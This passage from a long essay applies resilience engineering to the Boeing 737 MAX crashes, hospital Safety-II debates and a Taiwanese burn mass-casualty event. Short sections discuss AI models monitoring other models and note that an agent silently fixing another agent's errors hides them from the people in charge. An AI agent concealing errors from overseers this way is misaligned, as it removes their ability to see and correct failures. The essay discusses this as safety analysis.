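Many engineers would say none of this needs a theory of resilience. MCAS could push an airliner into the ground because of a false reading from one sensor, and comparing two sensors is standard practice. Since Boeing's fix, MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, and only once for each false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. KNKT believes a routine study of how each part could fail would have exposed the weakness. Leveson's hazard-based method, which the school's critics prefer, is designed to find dangerous commands of this kind.

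MCAS passed Boeing's hazard analysis. Engineers rated an unwanted activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and only those two higher ratings required them to trace every combination of faults that could cause it. The rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million.

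KNKT roughly estimated the sensor's actual failure rate at one per million hours, based on one failure in 500,000 flight hours (about 250 MAX aircraft flying 2,000 hours each) with two sensors per aircraft. That made a single sensor ten times better than a major rating required and ten times worse than a hazardous rating allowed, but one failure is very little to base a rate on. Older 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack faults, in 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. At that rate, a single sensor would come close to meeting even the hazardous limit, so the failure rate alone might not have been grounds for requiring a redesign. However, KNKT notes that a hazardous rating generally means using two sensors.

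The rating depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds and trim away the force on the column. On flight 610 the captain pulled back in less than two seconds, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. Boeing's simulator tests covered the 0.6-degree movement but not the 2.5-degree one. They also left out the false sensor reading, so the test pilots never faced a stick shaker and conflicting speeds at the same time. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

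In a 2016 article Woods called this kind of gap Doyle's catch, after the control theorist John Doyle. Simulation and prototyping tools now let engineers demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are ideal enough. Real conditions are seldom ideal, so a system needs much more robustness for daily use than for a demonstration. Boeing's tests showed that pilots could handle a small stabiliser movement when nothing else was wrong. Doyle's catch is a good reason to distrust such a result, but it doesn't help engineers choose which of the missing conditions to test.

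Dekker and Woods accept that ordinary sensor redundancy was available. They object that people explain each accident as a basic mistake with its own fix and so never see the pattern. The Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 also had one bad sensor, an altimeter that indicated the aircraft was already at the runway. The automatic throttle therefore idled the engines while the autopilot was still set to hold the approach path. They also point out that someone at Boeing asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and that test pilots dismissed the concern. Dekker and Woods want every risk analysis to treat misbehaviour by powerful automation as a top-level failure.

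The objection is right about MCAS itself. A false sensor reading is among the most foreseeable failures, someone at Boeing foresaw it, and comparing two sensors would very probably have prevented both crashes. The MAX, like Columbia, is therefore poor evidence that safety depends on coping with the unforeseeable. But "normal hazard analysis" has to mean something better than the rules required, because KNKT concluded that relying on one sensor met all certification requirements. The analysis made wrong assumptions about people, although researchers had spent more than twenty years documenting how crews actually respond when automation behaves unexpectedly.

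Dekker and Woods's remedy is itself a form of hazard analysis that covers more hazards and makes more realistic assumptions about pilots. They overstate their case when they call the risk inescapable. Two crashes caused by one badly designed function cannot establish that, and Dekker and Woods do not compare the crashes with cases where powerful automation has worked well.

### Eighteen incidents and accidents re-examined

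A broader study appeared in 2025. Rayo and colleagues went back over eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, and Woods summarises the results in his slides. They used process tracing, which means following an event step by step. In this case they followed the automation, and looked at how mismatches arose between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how they were resolved. They report six findings:

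- Automated systems can interfere with the crew and with each other. One system may overrule the pilots, hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in a state that is even harder to recover from.
- Automatic safeguards can fail too. If they miss a fault, they delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and if they raise a false alert, they can prompt the wrong action.
- Connections between systems can spread a failure, and can make backups that look independent fail together.
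- As automation becomes more complex, its misbehaviour becomes harder to diagnose, because the cues are ambiguous or other alerts bury them.
- Crews struggle to keep the automation's settings in step with events. They may not know which system has authority over what, and they may get control back late and abruptly.
- Time limits what crews can do, and misbehaving automation can itself make events move faster.

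The Ethiopian flight illustrates the third finding. One bad reading set off the stick shaker, distorted the captain's speed and altitude displays, gave the autopilot wrong data, left the automatic throttle without commands and triggered MCAS. A crew seeing all these symptoms had little reason to suspect a single cause.

According to Rayo and colleagues, it helped when crews reconfigured the automation by changing which systems were active and what each one controlled. The Lion Air crew of 28 October did this when they disconnected the trim motor and kept flying. Woods adds that this reconfiguration demands a lot of pilots, who get very little support for it.

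The study is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong with automation. All eighteen events involved some kind of trouble, so it cannot show how often such problems occur, or how often one automated system quietly fixes another's mistake. Its title refers to both help and hindrance from automation, but all six findings are about hindrance.

### What carries over to AI systems that check each other

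Some developers now use one AI model to monitor or correct another. The findings about failed safeguards and shared faults apply here almost unchanged, because they are not specific to flying. A monitor that misses a problem gives its operators false reassurance. Two models that read the same corrupted log, or learned from the same flawed data, can be wrong together, just as several cockpit systems were wrong because of one sensor. Engineers should therefore find out what a second model shares with the first before counting it as a safeguard.

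The finding about interference also applies to AI agents. An agent that silently repairs another agent's errors hides those errors from the people in charge, much as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 hid the approaching loss of control in 1985. Woods lists a related theme from the study, which is that people need to see new kinds of information when they monitor automation that is monitoring other automation. They have to know what the monitored system is doing, what the monitoring system has noticed or changed, and which of them currently has authority.

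Time pressure is more specific to aviation. A crew cannot stop in mid-air to think, whereas an engineer can often pause a software agent and inspect its work. That advantage disappears if the agent is running a live service or has already done something irreversible. Relying on crews to correct problems is also partly specific to aviation. An airliner has two trained pilots whose only job is that flight, while a person supervising dozens of agents may not be able to step in as they do.

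AI could make diagnosis harder or easier. MCAS followed fixed rules, so investigators could explain each activation from the flight data. Nobody can yet do the same for most decisions of a large learned model. But a model with broad knowledge might recognise that a 74.5-degree angle of attack is absurd in an aircraft climbing normally, which MCAS could not do. Developers can test how reliably a model notices implausible readings. The tests would need to include several false signals arriving at once, which Boeing's simulator sessions left out.

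## Hospitals: Safety-II and its critics

Rayo and colleagues studied only events in which something had gone wrong, and Erik Hollnagel thinks most safety work has the same bias. Safety-I is his name for trying to have as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-II, he wants organisations to study the far more common occasions when work goes well.

Health services took up Safety-II quickly. *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple* (Leistikow and Bal, 2020) reports that Dutch hospital, professional and patient federations made it one of the three pillars of their national patient safety strategy. In July 2019 the NHS in England also set out to build it into national policy. Both had reason to look for something new. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) notes that between 3 and 16 per cent of hospital patients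 are harmed by their care, and progress on reducing that share seems to have stalled.

### The argument for studying success

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) begins by noting that if one task in 10,000 fails, 9,999 succeed, yet regulators demand detailed reports on the failure and none on the successes. The failure rate in hospitals is much higher, and by some counts something goes wrong for up to 10 per cent of inpatients, but most care still goes well.

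The fact that successes outnumber failures proves little by itself, just as a fire investigator learns hardly anything from the houses that did not burn down. Hollnagel and colleagues also need the claim that success and failure in complex work come from the same source.

In the Safety-I view, work succeeds when people follow the procedure and fails when a part or a person malfunctions. Hollnagel and colleagues trace this view to the industrial plants of roughly 1965 to 1985, which were simple enough for engineers to analyse piece by piece. They think it never suited hospitals. Staff who followed every policy and guideline would have almost no time for patients, since some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force and a guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages.

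Hospital staff adjust what they do to suit the patients, colleagues and time they have. Most of these adjustments work. Now and then several ordinary ones combine badly, and a patient comes to harm although nobody did anything unusual. If that is right, strict rules can backfire by suppressing the adjustments that make care work. An investigator should first find out how a task normally succeeds, and safety staff should watch ordinary work instead of waiting for an accident.

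Hollnagel and colleagues also argue that Safety-II makes spending on safety easier to justify, because a hospital that counts only harm has less to show as it becomes safer. They would still keep Safety-I, since they accept that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods, and would use Safety-II for a growing number that are not.

### A sick patient and a two-hour rule

Work-as-imagined is work as rules and designers describe it, and work-as-done is what people actually do. *Room for resilience* (Weenink, Tresfon and colleagues, 2023) examines the gap between the two in six teams at three Dutch hospitals, using 35 interviews and 67.5 hours of observation. On one team's vascular surgery ward, nurses routinely took measurements such as vital signs and combined them into an early warning score. If the score crossed a threshold, the nurse had to tell a doctor and repeat the measurements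 within two hours.

A nurse described how a seriously ill patient with a bad score could be sent for a scan, so that three hours passed before the nurse could repeat the measurements. The computer then recorded the delay as a failure, even though the scan was a response to the bad score. Managers at this hospital used such records to identify individual nurses with low compliance and talk to them about improving.

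The rule suited a patient who stayed in bed. But the computer was partly right, because a very sick patient had gone three hours without a recorded check, which the rule was meant to prevent. Finding a gap between a rule and practice is not enough to tell which of the two should change.

Hollnagel explains many such gaps by a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. People rarely have time to be both quick and careful, so they give up some of one for the other. Keeping the patient on the ward for another set of measurements would have been more thorough but would have delayed the scan. Another nurse at the hospital refused to leave a patient in severe pain to search for a colleague. Hollnagel and colleagues add that being thorough now makes it possible to be efficient later, because a prepared team can act fast.

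Hollnagel attributes successful adjustment to four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. On the vascular ward, the nurses monitored patients with the score and responded by calling a doctor. They could have anticipated the late check by agreeing, before the patient left, who would repeat the measurements in the scanning department. To learn, the team would have had to notice that scans kept causing late checks, and then change either the rule or the way it handled scans.

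Weenink and colleagues found little organised learning of this kind. Staff often discussed individual patients but seldom met to discuss how the team handled a process in general. Managers mostly saw whether nurses had recorded a check, and seldom whether the check helped patients. One quality adviser admitted that the scores were a poor measure of good care, but wondered how managers could steer without them.

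The four abilities also apply to a whole hospital, as *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals monitored admissions and staff sickness, responded by changing shifts and moving non-urgent services elsewhere, anticipated later demand with forecasts, and learned from each wave before the next.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

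Verhagen and colleagues like the idea of Safety-II but list several reasons hospitals struggle to use it. The main one is that describing work does not improve it. Researchers often use Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps how variation in one activity affects others. It produces a detailed picture of everyday work but little guidance on what to do next. Hollnagel advises users to "dampen" variation that is getting out of control, but he does not explain how, so hospitals fall back on rules that restrict what people do. A participant in the Dutch study recalled their team using FRAM to write out many processes, "and then it falls silent again".

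There is also an almost unlimited amount of everyday work to study, and hospitals already struggle to investigate the adverse events that regulators expect them to examine. Verhagen and colleagues suggest adding to existing routines, so that surgeons who meet to review deaths and complications also discuss patients who recovered as expected. A Dutch surgical team tried this. In a survey that Birkeli and colleagues summarise, 61 per cent of respondents agreed that the meetings helped them reflect on their own decisions, and 74 per cent agreed that the new format helped with paperwork.

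Verhagen and colleagues see a paradox in judging Safety-II by the number of adverse events, since its supporters criticise that measure. They would rather assess the four abilities directly, perhaps with portfolios like those that trainees keep. The paradox is less serious than it sounds, because a hospital can change how it learns and still want fewer harmed patients. Someone also has to show that stronger abilities reduce that harm.

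Few studies have shown that Safety-II improves work in hospitals. Birkeli and colleagues screened 5,298 records published up to February 2023 and found 22 articles describing 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Five of the articles reported no empirical test, and most of the others relied on what staff said in surveys and interviews. In a French children's hospital, 88 per cent of the intensive care staff who replied agreed that stress in emergencies had fallen, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The review left out FRAM studies, but Verhagen and colleagues found that researchers using FRAM also struggle to show any improvement in the work they describe.

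Two British studies measured more than opinions:

- In a children's intensive care unit, staff who prescribed antibiotics especially well, or gave new ones promptly, received a written report explaining what they had done right. Use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 per cent, and use of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, fell by 17.6 per cent.
- In an acute medical unit, staff chose a "save of the month", worked out why care had gone well and tried to make those factors more reliable. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half. Birkeli and colleagues give the rates as 4.3 per 100 before and 1.1 per 1,000 after. The first figure is probably a misprint for 4.3 per 1,000, which would make the fall about 74 per cent.

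Birkeli and colleagues rate both studies as high quality but call the designs in their review mostly descriptive. Rates in a single unit can fall for many reasons, such as new staff or a return to normal after a bad year. Less antibiotic use is desirable because it slows resistance, but it does not show that patients did better. Neither result tests the theory behind Safety-II, because praise for good prescribing might work just as well if success and failure had different causes.

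A Swedish neonatal intensive care unit had less success. Staff spent five to ten minutes each afternoon discussing how they had succeeded that day. Most survey comparisons showed no change in safety culture, although the low response rate may have distorted the result. The conversations produced many examples of learning and responding, fewer of anticipating and only one of monitoring, perhaps because people remember what they did more easily than what they were watching for.

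Verhagen and colleagues propose another kind of evidence by reinterpreting successful programmes that predate Safety-II. They see the surgical safety checklist, for example, as a way for a team to prepare for surprises as well as a list of precautions. This is a reasonable account of why a checklist might work, but it is weak support for Safety-II because supporters of Safety-I can cite the same checklist as evidence for their own approach.

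### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published a long critique of Safety-II in 2020 and later restated it for healthcare. She argues that Hollnagel misdescribes her profession, and she calls Safety-I a straw man. She points out that hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak, and that preventing accidents has always been the main aim of safety engineering. Engineers know they cannot foresee everything, and they call what they miss "unknown unknowns". Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety, which protects employees from injury, with the safety of engineered systems such as aircraft.

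She is right that describing safety work as purely reactive is a caricature, but her account supports part of Hollnagel's description. She writes that standard safety engineering explains accidents as chains of failures that start from a root cause, which she thinks is inadequate for complex systems. Safety-I also resembles what many workplace safety departments do. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, whose common tasks included checking compliance, investigating accidents and auditing behaviour, but also assessing risks in advance.

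Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, takes a position between them, arguing that much of what hospitals do in the name of Safety-I departs from the systems thinking it was meant to apply. If so, hospitals could improve by practising Safety-I properly.

Leveson's objection to the phrase "goes right" is harder to answer. More things going right does not necessarily mean fewer going wrong. A chemical plant may release more toxic waste as a result of meeting its daily quota, and a hospital that cuts staff to save money has also achieved a goal. On the vascular ward, the prompt scan was a success and the late check was a failure, both within the same three hours. Aiming for "as many things as possible go right" gives a manager no way to weigh one against the other.

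She also finds it hard to understand Hollnagel's claim that success and failure happen in the same way. If one driver brakes in time to avoid a collision and another doesn't brake and has an accident, the investigator needs to know why the second driver didn't brake. Hollnagel's claim makes more sense for shortcuts. A nurse who skips a check usually does no harm, but the same habit may one day contribute to a death.

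Leveson's most important objection is that if a shortcut usually turns out well, each success teaches people that it is safe. She draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour and usually find out where it is only by crossing it. Even then, nothing bad may happen, so they wrongly conclude that what they did was safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with changes in how operators worked, caused it to give a patient a massive overdose.

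The Columbia accident fits Leveson's objection well, because every safe landing after a foam strike counted as something that went right. Hollnagel and colleagues could fairly reply that NASA counted the landings without studying them. They warn readers to stay alert to possible failure, and anyone who looked closely at how the flights had succeeded would have seen the damage. Their reply depends on investigators examining how each success happened, which takes far more work than recording it.

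### Safety as control

Leveson calls her approach Safety-III, mainly for convenience, since parts of it are about 70 years old. She defines safety as freedom from losses that the stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that can lead to such a loss. Engineers should eliminate hazards if they can, make them rarer if they cannot, and limit the damage as a last resort. For example, nurses sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, so that food or medicine goes where it should not. Training makes this error less common, but connectors that physically do not fit the wrong line prevent it.

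Her theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains them as failures of control in loops of action and feedback, instead of as the result of a single chain of events. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and relies on a model of the process's state. Control fails if the model is wrong, the action is missing or unsuitable, or the feedback does not arrive in time. MCAS, for example, acted on a wrong model of the aircraft's angle.

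Leveson gives a real hospital case in which a patient went into surgery without a drug they needed. A conventional analysis might name the nurse's omission as the root cause. The control loop shows more:

| Part of the loop | In this case |
|---|---|
| Controller | The nurse and the doctor, each of whom thought someone else was giving the drug |
| Model of the process | The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had followed |
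| Control action | Giving the drug, which nobody did |
| Controlled process | Preparing a patient for a type of surgery that was new to the hospital |
| Feedback | The handover did not cover the drug, and the electronic record gave no easy way to see that it was missing |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same reasoning before an accident. Analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw the control loops. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it at all, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

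In the surgical case, the loss is serious harm to the patient, and the hazard is starting the operation without the drug. This could happen because nobody is responsible for giving the drug, the nurse's knowledge is out of date, or the surgeon cannot tell whether the patient has had it. Each cause suggests a requirement. The hospital could name the person responsible, review patient preparation whenever it introduces a new operation, and forbid surgeons to start until the record shows that the patient has had the drug.

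This is more specific than advice to learn from everyday work. But the hospital used Leveson's methods only after the same thing had happened three times, so the case shows that the methods can explain an accident but not that they would have predicted it. To predict it, the analysts would have had to know that the new operation changed which drugs were needed. A Safety-II researcher watching an ordinary handover might also have noticed that nobody was clearly responsible for the drug.

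Leveson agrees with the resilience engineers that people are essential for dealing with unexpected events, but she objects to relying on their adaptability without designing for it. People need timely information showing that something is wrong, and they need some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, highly trained operators could do little because the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement. Her conditions closely resemble the observability and redirectability that Woods and Sarter wanted in cockpits.

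On the vascular ward, she would probably define the hazard as a patient getting worse without anyone noticing. The remedy would be to make sure that someone measured the patient's vital signs during the scan. A team with the ability to anticipate that Hollnagel describes would do the same. The two theories differ more in how they reach the remedy than in the remedy itself.

### Weak evidence on both sides

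Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticizes Safety-II and related movements in workplace safety more bluntly. Cooper describes their main ideas as untested and finds no peer-reviewed evidence on whether any of them is valid. Cooper also argues that their supporters use Safety-I methods when they have an actual problem to solve, which fits what Verhagen and colleagues found when hospitals tried to act on FRAM. The claim about evidence is slightly overstated, because the British antibiotic and cardiac arrest studies had already appeared. However, those were two small successes in hospitals, and they do not validate a general theory of safety.

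Provan and colleagues, who include Woods and Dekker, had noted that the conventional approach has a similar problem. They found no compelling evidence that employing safety professionals makes organisations safer. This weakens the case for leaving things as they are without strengthening the case for Safety-II.

Leveson can cite a much better record in aviation, where accident rates have fallen sharply. But the industry did many things at once, including regulation, pilot training and better aircraft, so we can't tell from its record how much any one method contributed. For hospitals, she cites a 2014 US government report that credited significant improvements to changes in the wider system, such as payment incentives and information sharing. That supports looking beyond individual nurses and doctors, but it does not test STAMP. She calls early uses of her approach in healthcare "very promising",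 and her examples include several theses and workshop talks. She does not report that patients suffered less harm in hospitals that adopted it.

Supporters of Safety-II mostly answer their critics by saying that hospitals need both approaches. Provan and colleagues distinguish centralised control, in which an organisation decides what is safe and enforces it, from guided adaptability, in which it helps people decide when and how to depart from the plan. They accept that safety professionals must know when to enforce the rules and when to support a change. Verhagen and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that strict routines suit repeatable work, such as a specialised clinic repeating one procedure, while staff need more freedom with patients who have several illnesses.

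Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) also finds the two sides compatible, at least in their milder forms. Depending on people to adapt can be both dangerous, as Leveson believes, and inevitable, as resilience engineers believe. But Leveson complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking successful methods and then recommends keeping them, and she fears that Safety-II will divert money and attention from what works.

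Sorting hospital work into routine and variable tasks is a sensible but incomplete compromise. Preparing a patient for surgery looked routine until the hospital introduced an operation that needed a different drug. Hospitals also have to notice when a task moves from one group to the other, and neither theory offers a tested way to do that.

Both sides also pay too little attention to the size of the risk. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) observes that the literature on these approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree. Hollnagel and colleagues advise hospitals to choose which events to study by how often they happen rather than how much harm they do. That may be good advice for small medication errors, whose harm adds up, but it is bad advice where one rare failure could do more damage than all the common ones together.

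### What a record of success can show about an AI system

AI developers face the same dispute when they decide whether months of successful use justify giving a system more authority. A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. An AI agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure. Completing that many without a failure rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day.

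Even this calculation assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. As users come to trust a system, they may give it harder work and check the results less, much as operators changed how they used the Therac-25. Leveson compares learning from success to prescribing an approved drug for a new purpose. A patient's recovery does not prove that the new use is safe, so doctors need a controlled study.

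A record is more useful if it shows how the system succeeded. Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for managing patients' blood-thinning drugs around surgery, though this was not officially part of the job. If a plan departed from normal practice, the secretary phoned the doctors to ask whether they had meant it. The patients' results alone would suggest that the official process worked, but someone who watched the secretary would learn how often it nearly failed and how much depended on one person.

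Users of an AI system may play the same part by quietly correcting its mistakes. If they do, the people and the system produce the good results together, and a developer who removes human review because the results are good removes one of the reasons for them. Developers can record how often users correct the system, how serious the mistakes were, and whether users caught them by a routine check or by luck. Unlike a count of successes, these records give some indication of the safety margin.

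They still need Leveson's definition of a hazard to decide which corrections matter. One deleted database that somebody happened to restore can matter far more than a thousand corrections of style. They also need to be careful about incentives. Leveson describes industries that rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents. People in those industries reported fewer incidents, and serious accidents increased. If a company rewards teams whose AI systems need few corrections, some teams will stop recording corrections.

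Developers have one advantage over hospitals: they can test an AI system until it fails, whereas nobody may deliberately push a patient past the boundary of safe care to find out where it is. Developers can put the system in an isolated environment, withhold information, add conflicting instructions and make the tasks harder. This directly measures the margin under the tested conditions, and records of everyday use can help developers choose which conditions to test.

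## Emergency departments: the theory of graceful extensibility

Disasters sometimes push whole hospitals past their limits. On the evening of 27 June 2015, a cloud of cornstarch powder exploded at a water-park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan, injuring 499 people. Many victims wore flammable swimwear, and their burns covered 44 per cent of the body on average. Within six hours, the victims had reached 36 hospitals. Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, studied how the emergency departments coped.

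### What ran out and who helped

Chuang and colleagues interviewed 34 people at four of the hospitals and rebuilt a timeline of each emergency department from its records. They measured a department's normal capacity by its number of observation and resuscitation beds.

| Hospital | Normal capacity | Patients before the first burn victim | Burn victims received | Peak number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
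| Mackay Memorial, Tamsui branch | 32 | 43 | 60 | 88 |
| Taipei Hospital | 23 | 17 | 30 | 35 |
| Wan Fang | 30 | 26 | 15 | 37 |
| Shuang Ho | 38 | 27 | 13 | 35 |

Mackay Memorial was about 20 minutes' drive from the park. Its first burn victims arrived 35 minutes after the explosion, before there was any clear news of it, and the department was already over capacity. Chuang and colleagues write that the peak was almost four times normal capacity, but by their own figures it was 2.75 times. Doctors put breathing tubes into 20 patients, and the department ran short of breathing equipment, stretchers and ambulances.

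Staff improvised. The head nurse borrowed equipment from other units without the usual paperwork and took stretchers from ambulance crews. People with milder burns rinsed their own wounds in shower rooms and meeting rooms. Doctors kept moving patients into whatever space they could find, until the department was close to gridlock. About 50 minutes after the first wave, a manager from another hospital in the same network arrived and reorganised the department. Staff cleared the chairs from the waiting room, controlled who came in and hung an identifying sheet on each burn patient's drip stand.

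Taipei Hospital was smaller, had no burn specialists, and had never handled more than 15 casualties from one incident. But a vice president who was away from the hospital saw an early news report and alerted the emergency and surgical managers before any victims arrived. *Coping With a Mass Casualty* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2019) describes how the hospital treated 30 burn victims alongside 35 other patients for more than five hours. Its emergency department and intensive care beds filled up, critical supplies ran out, and its clinicians were close to their limit.

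The surgical director took charge of burn care, and nurses learned to dress burns on the spot. Staff moved most of the other emergency patients to the lobby. When the department ran out of burn ointment, an intensive care nurse went back to her own unit to "liberate" some, and allied hospitals sent more (Chuang, Woods and Hou, 2022, *Adaptation Patterns to Cope with Burn Mass Casualty Incidents*).

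Some of the improvisation was wasted or caused new problems. Wan Fang prepared its lobby for busloads of people with mild burns, but fewer came than expected, and some of them had severe burns. Hospitals registered some patients twice and missed others. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Explanation of how the EMS system for mass casualty incidents* (2015) describes a central system that hospitals used to report the injured people they were treating. Busy staff put off these reports, so the list of casualties was incomplete when officials most needed it.

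Fifteen of the victims (3 per cent) died, a rate Chuang and colleagues call remarkably low by international standards. They credit the improvisation more than the hospitals' emergency plans, which did not fully cover what happened. That is plausible, but it may also have helped that the victims were young and that ambulances and private cars had spread them across many hospitals. The interviews took place at least a year and a half later, so knowing the outcome may have influenced people's accounts.

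### What the theory is meant to explain

Woods published his theory of graceful extensibility in 2018, while also working on the Taiwanese research. The explosion therefore illustrates the theory well but is not an independent test of it.

The theory assumes that resources are finite and change is constant, the same two assumptions behind Woods's claim that no list of failures can be complete. It tries to explain why some systems keep adapting for a long time while others adapt once and later collapse. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) notes that Woods calls the long-term success sustained adaptability and wants an explanation that works at any scale. He therefore writes about "units", which can be a nurse, a department, a hospital or a whole health service.

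Each unit can handle a certain range of demands, and its capacity for manoeuvre is the part of that range it has not yet used. When none is left, the unit is saturated. Taipei Hospital's emergency department had six free places when the first burn victim arrived, while Mackay Memorial's had none. A department with free beds can still be saturated if it has no ointment or no one to insert a breathing tube.

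Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, explains that he needed a new term because people use the word resilience in many different ways. Slides by Woods that the FAA (2022) published distinguish four meanings, each of which has an equivalent in an emergency department:

- Rebound is recovery after a shock. Mackay Memorial returned to regular emergency work at about 2 a.m.
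- Robustness covers the disruptions that planners expect. Most hospitals have a plan for a bus crash and enough spare capacity to carry it out.
- Graceful extensibility matters where such plans run out, as they did at Taipei Hospital, which had no burn specialists.
- Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep doing this for years, as staff, budgets and threats change.

More robustness does not necessarily cure brittleness. A hospital that buys more trauma beds can handle a bigger bus crash, but it may be no better prepared for a night when it runs short of something else. Woods (2018) points out that the ability to change a plan has to exist before anyone needs it. The vice president's call worked because surgeons were available and willing to work in another department.

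### The ten proto-theorems

Woods sets out the theory as ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems. The hospital examples here come from the explosion. The first group is about managing the risk of saturation:

1. Every unit can adapt only so far. Mackay Memorial had a fixed number of beds and few people who could insert breathing tubes.
2. Events beyond that range will keep happening, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle. Taipei Hospital's record was 15 casualties, and then it received 30.
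3. Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its range before it runs out. Taipei Hospital called in its surgical managers and moved patients to the lobby.

Surfing Complexity's *The danger of hidden functional roles* (2021) explains that a unit at risk of saturation can deploy, mobilise or generate capacity. In a hospital, this could mean assigning doctors already on duty, calling in others from home, or teaching nurses a new skill.

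The second group is about networks of units:

4. No unit can manage the risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate. Taipei Hospital's emergency department needed its surgeons, its intensive care unit and other hospitals.
5. Neighbours can widen or narrow a unit's range. Emergency patients with breathing tubes had to wait for intensive care beds. Intensive care staff freed some by asking the families of stable patients to agree to a move.
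6. Neighbours also change the pressures on a unit, and with them the best available compromise. As victims kept arriving at Mackay Memorial, a plastic surgeon suggested putting off the burn ointment so that patients could leave for the wards sooner.

The third group is about limits that units can work around but never remove:

7. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it. It needs one kind of capacity for normal demand and another for stretching, and each limits the other. A nurse whom managers keep free for emergencies cannot also be fully occupied with routine work.
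8. Every unit has a local position, and no position in the network is best for everything. The government's emergency operation centre could see more of the disaster than any hospital, but it still gave Wan Fang the wrong idea of who was coming.
9. Every viewpoint reveals some things and hides others, but people can compensate by comparing several. Doctors inside Mackay Memorial's department were looking for space for the next patient. The manager who walked in from outside could see that the whole room was jammed.
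10. Units misjudge their own capacity and each other's, so they have to keep checking. Chuang, Woods and Hou found that a hospital with very little burn ointment could recognise a coming shortage more easily than one with a moderate stock.

The fifth and tenth statements have consequences that hospital plans easily miss. A plan that lists each department's beds doesn't show whether the departments will lend them to each other, and a department that seems well supplied may be the last to notice a shortage.

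### Why performance changes near the limit

When a department is far from saturation, staff can aim for efficiency. They follow the standard procedure, complete the records and wait for the right specialist. Close to saturation, they also have to keep enough capacity for the next patients, and habits that are normally good can then cause harm. Mackay Memorial first registered burn victims in the usual way, but their identities soon got mixed up, so staff switched to a numbering system for mass casualties.

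Arithmetic explains part of the difference. In the most basic model of a queue, with one server and random arrival and treatment times, the average number of people waiting is u² ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. That average rises from about three people at 80 per cent of capacity to about 18 at 95 per cent. In a department that can treat 20 patients an hour, this happens when arrivals increase from 16 to 19 an hour. A manager who has only seen the department at 80 per cent has little reason to expect such a jump.

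Emergency medicine has its own terms for this change. Under conventional capacity, staff work as usual. Under contingency capacity, they use unusual spaces, people or supplies with little effect on care. Under crisis capacity, they can no longer meet the usual standards and do the best they can. Chuang and colleagues place Mackay Memorial's night in the crisis category, Taipei Hospital's and Wan Fang's in contingency and Shuang Ho's in conventional. These categories already cover much of the seventh proto-theorem. Woods adds the claim that the two kinds of capacity trade off against each other, so a hospital that cuts every idle bed and hour to save money also reduces its ability to stretch.

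### An example of calling for help too late

Suppose an emergency department can treat 20 patients an hour and normally receives 16. After a disaster, arrivals jump to 32 an hour and stay there. Extra staff could treat another 16 an hour, but they need two hours to reach the department.

If the manager calls them at once, the backlog grows by 12 an hour for two hours and peaks at 24. The department can then treat 36 patients an hour, four more than arrive, so it clears the backlog in six more hours.

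If the manager waits three hours before calling, the extra staff arrive after five hours. By then the backlog is 60 patients, and clearing it takes another 15 hours. A waiting room with 40 places would have been full after 3 hours and 20 minutes. Patients wait a combined 600 hours instead of 96. The hospital has the same staff in both cases, so the extra waiting comes entirely from the later call.

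To keep the backlog within 40, the manager has to call no later than 1 hour and 20 minutes after the jump, when only 16 people are waiting and more than half of the places are empty. A manager who waits for the room to look full will call two hours too late. Woods makes the same point about firefighting, where a commander who requests more crews only once the need is certain has waited too long. Commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve.

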